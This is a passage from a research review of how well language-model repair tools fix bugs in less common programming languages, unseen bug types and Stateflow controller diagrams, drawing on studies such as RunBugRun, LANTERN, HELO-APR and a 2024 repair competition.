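| | with failing test | 32.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% | 40.1% |

When given the failing test, o3-mini did best in every language except Python. JavaScript went from one of o3-mini's two worst languages to its best, so the earlier low score mostly reflected missing information about the bug. Much of the weakness in Python came from formatting, because Python uses indentation to mark blocks of code and most models often indented their patches wrongly. An automatic formatter might partly correct this.

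The study can't isolate the effect of language, because each language has its own projects and bugs. All four languages are also popular, so the results provide little evidence about rare ones.

Another problem in unfamiliar projects is that nobody has marked the faulty function. For the Java bugs, Campos and colleagues ran a localisation tool and gave the models the three functions it ranked most suspicious, but not the failing test. The faulty function was among the three for only 28 of 100 bugs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 19.0% to 2.8%.

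### The 2024 repair competition

Campos and colleagues also cite the first international repair competition, held in 2024, as evidence that repair tools fail on new bugs. They report that the best tool correctly fixed 5 of 50 unseen Java bugs, but the published scores imply that it fixed only one.

*Program Repair Competition 2024* (Shariffdeen, Noller and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which tools could submit up to five patches per bug. A patch earned 4 points if it passed all the public and hidden tests, and 1 or 2 if it was partly correct. The score for a bug was the average over its patches, and a tool's total was the sum over all bugs. According to APR-Comp's *Competition Results*, the winner, ET, submitted five correct patches and one partly correct patch, for a total of 6.

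Five correct patches for one bug average 4, and a partly correct patch for another bug adds 2, for a total of exactly 6. If the correct patches had covered two bugs, the total would have been at least 6.5. The figure of 5 out of 50 therefore seems to be a count of patches rather than bugs.

This result reflects the limits of the 2024 tools more than the difficulty of the fixes. Shariffdeen and colleagues attribute it to fault localisation. Most of the programs needed Java 11 or later, which the localisation software in the competing tools did not support. The organisers' own GPT-4 tool was given only ten lines on either side of each suspicious line and fixed none of the real-world bugs.

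Later systems do much better on recent bugs. Wu and colleagues gave DebugRepair the fault locations for a set of recent bugs, and it fixed about half of them. GPT-5.2, which had to find the faults itself, solved 64% of the February SWE-rebench tasks. These bugs differ from those in the competition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but easier tasks are unlikely to explain a rise from one bug in 50 to around half or more.

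### Leaving a language out of training

An older experiment comes closest to a clean test of repair in unfamiliar languages. In *RunBugRun*, Prenner and Robbes (2023) collected about 450,000 faulty contest programs in eight languages, each with a correction that changes one to six tokens. They fine-tuned a small version of CodeT5 on this data and had it propose five fixes per test program, without telling it where the fault was. For 59.8% of the programs, at least one fix passed the tests.

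They then trained two more models for each language, one without any examples in that language and one with nothing else.

| Test language | Training fixes in it | All eight languages | Without this language | Only this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | over 100,000 | 69.0% | 26.2% | 66.8% |
| C++ | over 100,000 | 54.9% | 26.3% | 53.7% |
| C | over 23,000 | 64.4% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| Java | 8,000–13,000 | 62.9% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
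| Ruby | 8,000–13,000 | 47.6% | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Go | just over 1,000 | 47.8% | 1.1% | 16.0% |
| PHP | just under 1,000 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| JavaScript | just under 1,000 | 44.5% | 34.4% | 16.2% |

When the model trained on all eight languages, the correlation between the number of training fixes in a language and success in that language was 0.33. With only eight languages, one this large could easily arise by chance. PHP had about a tenth as many training examples as Ruby, but the model repaired more of its bugs.

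Training data from other languages can make up for a shortage in the target language. The model repaired more C and Java programs after training on the other seven languages than after training on C or Java alone, probably because both languages resemble C++.

A model with no Go examples repaired 1.1% of the Go programs, a model with only Go examples repaired 16.0%, and a model with examples from both Go and the other languages repaired 47.8%. The other languages apparently taught the model a good deal about repair that it could use on Go programs only after seeing some Go.

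Transfer may be harder in practice than in this experiment, for two reasons. The training and test sets contain solutions to the same contest problems, so a model tested on a Go program may have been trained on a correct C++ solution to the same problem. Prenner and Robbes also withheld each language only from fine-tuning, and CodeT5's pretraining data may have included it.

### Translating the bug or the training data

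One way to repair a program in a less common language is to translate it into a better-known one, repair it there, and translate the result back. Luo, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement*, built LANTERN to do this. It first tries a repair without translation, and if that fails, the model chooses another language based on the bug and on which languages have worked for similar bugs. LANTERN can run up to 11 rounds, each in a different language.

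In one example, a Python program had to count the numbers in a range that have exactly one zero in binary. It checked every number in the range and ran out of time. When the model repaired the Python directly, it kept the slow search. After translation to C++, the model instead generated the numbers with exactly one zero, of which there were fewer than 2,000, and counted those in the range. The same method worked after translation back to Python.

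Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to test LANTERN, which translates buggy code into another language for repair, on 5,068 contest bugs in 11 languages. Rust improved the most, with pass@10 rising 22 percentage points from 65.6%. Part of this gain came from the additional attempts, since repeating the repair without translation also raised pass@10, though to a level 16.6 points lower. ChatRepair, which repairs code in its original language, gained 18.3 points on Rust, so translation was only about 4 points better than ordinary feedback.

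Translation also helped with well-known languages. LANTERN solved 110 of 300 Python issues from SWE-bench Lite, while a similar system without translation solved 95. Translating the code may help because it leads the model to a different solution, even if the model knows the original language well.

Each translation can introduce mistakes. For 7.6% of the fixed bugs, the code became wrong again when it was translated back into the original language. The method also requires a model that is competent in the other language.

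*HELO-APR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translated the training data, starting with 10,000 C++ fixes, rather than translating each new bug. Training on the C++ fixes alone can make a model answer in the wrong language. After such training, 31.6% of CodeLlama-7B's first answers to Ruby bugs were valid C++.

Their method has four steps:

1. Discard bugs that cannot occur in the target language, such as mistakes in C++ pointer arithmetic.
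2. Translate the corrected C++ program into Ruby or Rust, and keep the translation if it passes generated tests.
3. Insert the equivalent bug into the translation, and check that it fails in the same way as the original.
4. Train the repair model on the C++ fixes, then on matched pairs in both languages, and finally on the Ruby or Rust fixes alone.

The table shows the share of contest bugs that DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, repaired with one patch and with five.

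| Method | Ruby, one | Ruby, five | Rust, one | Rust, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.8% | 43.7% | 37.6% | 54.9% |
| C++ fixes only | 27.9% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% |
| Translated fixes only | 36.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% | 53.8% |
| All training stages | 41.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| LANTERN, no extra training | 30.6% | 50.5% | 38.2% | 63.0% |

Adding the C++ fixes and matched pairs to the translated fixes raised success in both languages, which is good evidence that knowledge of repair can carry over from one language to another. The quality of the translated data mattered even more. Without the checks in steps 2 and 3, single-patch success in Ruby fell to 5.0%, far below the untrained model's rate.

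These results come from short programs. On Ruby bugs from real projects, Wang and colleagues measured only how closely the text of the patches resembled the developers' fixes. The similarity increased, but that does not show that the model repaired more bugs. The two translation studies also used models weaker than today's best, which may have much smaller performance gaps between languages.

### Withholding a type of bug

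Few experiments remove a repair category from training, and none of those discussed here removes one from all of the model's training data, including pretraining data.

Yasunaga and Liang's syntax-repair experiment comes closest to testing how much missing training examples matter. Repair improved most for errors that the original training data had barely covered. This shows that missing examples can matter a great deal, but the experiment covered only a small model and errors that a parser can check.

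Other studies withhold a type of security flaw from part of a repair system. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a tool that looks up past security fixes before it writes a patch. Researchers tested it on 23 flaws, most of which belonged to CWE types missing from its database. It fully repaired 10 and partly repaired 5. The underlying model could have learned about these types in training, so the test shows only that the tool can sometimes repair flaws without a close match in its database.

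*RESCUE* (2025) reports a similar test for writing secure code rather than repairing it. Looking up security advice improved results by 3.9 points on average for CWE types missing from the knowledge base. Different types can share a pattern, as the many kinds of buffer overflow do, so a new CWE type may not need a new kind of fix.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse outside its training data. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), CodeLlama-7B wrote 30 flaws in a broader test before fine-tuning and at least 50 after ordinary fine-tuning on secure code. A method that trained the model on its own mistakes lowered the number to 27. *A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) found that fine-tuning helped CodeBERT and CodeT5 much less on new datasets, especially when the code differed in language or structure.

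The contest data gives weak evidence that a model can make kinds of fixes that are uncommon. Across the labels that Prenner and Robbes assigned to fixes, the correlation between a label's frequency and the model's success was 0.09. Adding a missing PHP tag was fairly rare but had the highest success rate. However, this may not extend to kinds of fixes with no examples, and the correlation does not separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

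AlphaRepair fixed dozens of Defects4J bugs using a model trained without bug-fix pairs, so its training had no paired examples of any type of repair. This suggests that training on ordinary code is enough for some fixes, although the corrected files may have been in the training data.

Even after these experiments, nobody knows how much a large model's success on a type of bug would fall if it had never seen that type fixed. The drop might be small for a missing null check, which the model can infer from working code, and large for a fix that depends on an unusual rule. Without an experiment that measures this drop, we can't tell from a good score on a new benchmark whether the model could handle a new kind of repair.

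### Repairing a diagram

Engineers often design the controllers of physical machines in Simulink, a program for building and simulating systems as diagrams. Its Stateflow component represents a controller as a chart of states, such as "door open", joined by arrows called transitions. Each state and transition has a short text label with actions or conditions. A fault may be in a label or in the chart itself, such as an arrow that starts at the wrong state.

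*Hype Meets Reality* (Irshad, Valle and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models could improve FlowRepair, an existing repair tool for such charts. FlowRepair ranks states and transitions by how likely they are to be faulty, applies one of 15 kinds of change, and simulates the result. If a change does not fix the fault but makes the failure shorter, less severe or later, FlowRepair keeps it and tries further changes to the same part of the chart.

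The researchers replaced 10 of the 15 kinds of change with a language model that rewrote one label at a time. They kept the other five, which alter the chart's structure. The prompt contained the label, the available variables and a few examples, but not the rest of the chart or the results of earlier simulations.

They ran each version five times, for an hour each time, on 19 faulty models of a pacemaker, a fridge, a door and an elevator. An engineer checked the patches that passed the tests.

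| What rewrites the labels | Faulty models with a passing patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRepair's own rules | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5 | 4 |

All three language models repaired a fridge controller by removing half of a redundant condition. The prompt's examples contained almost the same fix, so this success is weak evidence that they can repair unfamiliar bugs.

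Irshad and colleagues give several reasons for the failures. The language models produced many changes that did not help, and simulating each one used up part of the hour. The models struggled when the fix needed an exact value or a missing expression, and they could not see the chart's structure. They also received no feedback on why a patch had failed or whether it had made the failure shorter.

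Some of the missed fixes are familiar edits, such as changing `==` to `>=`, `*` to `+`, or 1 to −1. Models routinely make such edits in ordinary code, so the unusual domain probably doesn't fully explain the misses. A model often cannot determine from the label alone whether anything is wrong, let alone which value is right.

The comparison also favours FlowRepair in some ways. Its developers tuned its settings on the same four systems, and the hour of running time includes the language model's response time. The study does not test a current agent that could read the whole chart, run simulations and revise its patch. Irshad and colleagues attribute the result to this way of using language models, not to a general limit on what the models can repair.

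GPT-5.5 also fixed one fault that FlowRepair never repaired. In a pacemaker controller, a fixed value of 125 had replaced the formula `VENT_Sensitivity/5*100`. Neither 5 nor 100 appears in the faulty label. GPT-5.5 may have generalised from the standard conversion to a percentage, or it may have recalled the fix from the benchmark, which was public before the model's release.

### Generalisation or familiar edits

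Current agents solve many tasks that developers posted after the agents' training data ended. They may generalise, inferring what a program should do and deriving the change from that. They may instead combine small edits that are common in their training data, using tests to find a combination that works.

A model that repairs an unfamiliar bug may be reasoning about the cause or choosing among familiar edits. Success on new tasks is consistent with both, because a new bug can need an old fix. So are the large gains from test information in Campos and colleagues' study, because an error message helps with either.

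The Stateflow study doesn't clearly support the second reading. One Stateflow model of a fridge contained two faults, and none of the three language models repaired it. All three could repair one of the faults alone, but none could repair the other alone. That is enough to explain the failure, although Irshad and colleagues suggest that the language models struggle to coordinate related edits.

The interpretations also overlap, because a programmer who fixes an unfamiliar bug mostly uses familiar operations too, and choosing the right ones for a new situation is a form of generalisation. Their predictions differ when tests no longer guide the search, or when familiar edits lead away from the correct fix.

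Researchers could test whether an agent depends on feedback after each edit by giving it programs that need two edits. Suppose the agent makes each edit correctly 80% of the time when a bug needs only that one. If its successes are independent, it should repair about 64% of the programs that need both. The test would use two sets of programs with bugs that are equally hard to diagnose. In the first set, each edit makes another test pass, while in the second, no additional test passes until both edits are in place. If success stayed near 64% on the first set but dropped sharply on the second, the agent would probably depend on feedback after each edit.

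Researchers could use an invented programming language to test whether a repair agent depends on familiar edits, without retraining a large model. They would give the agent a manual for the language and a set of faulty programs, along with the same programs in Python. Some of the language's rules would make the usual fix wrong. For example, if lists started at position 1 and ranges included their last element, a correction copied from Python would introduce a new fault. If the agent repaired these programs nearly as often as the Python ones, without many more test runs, it would be applying the manual's rules to bugs it could not have seen before.
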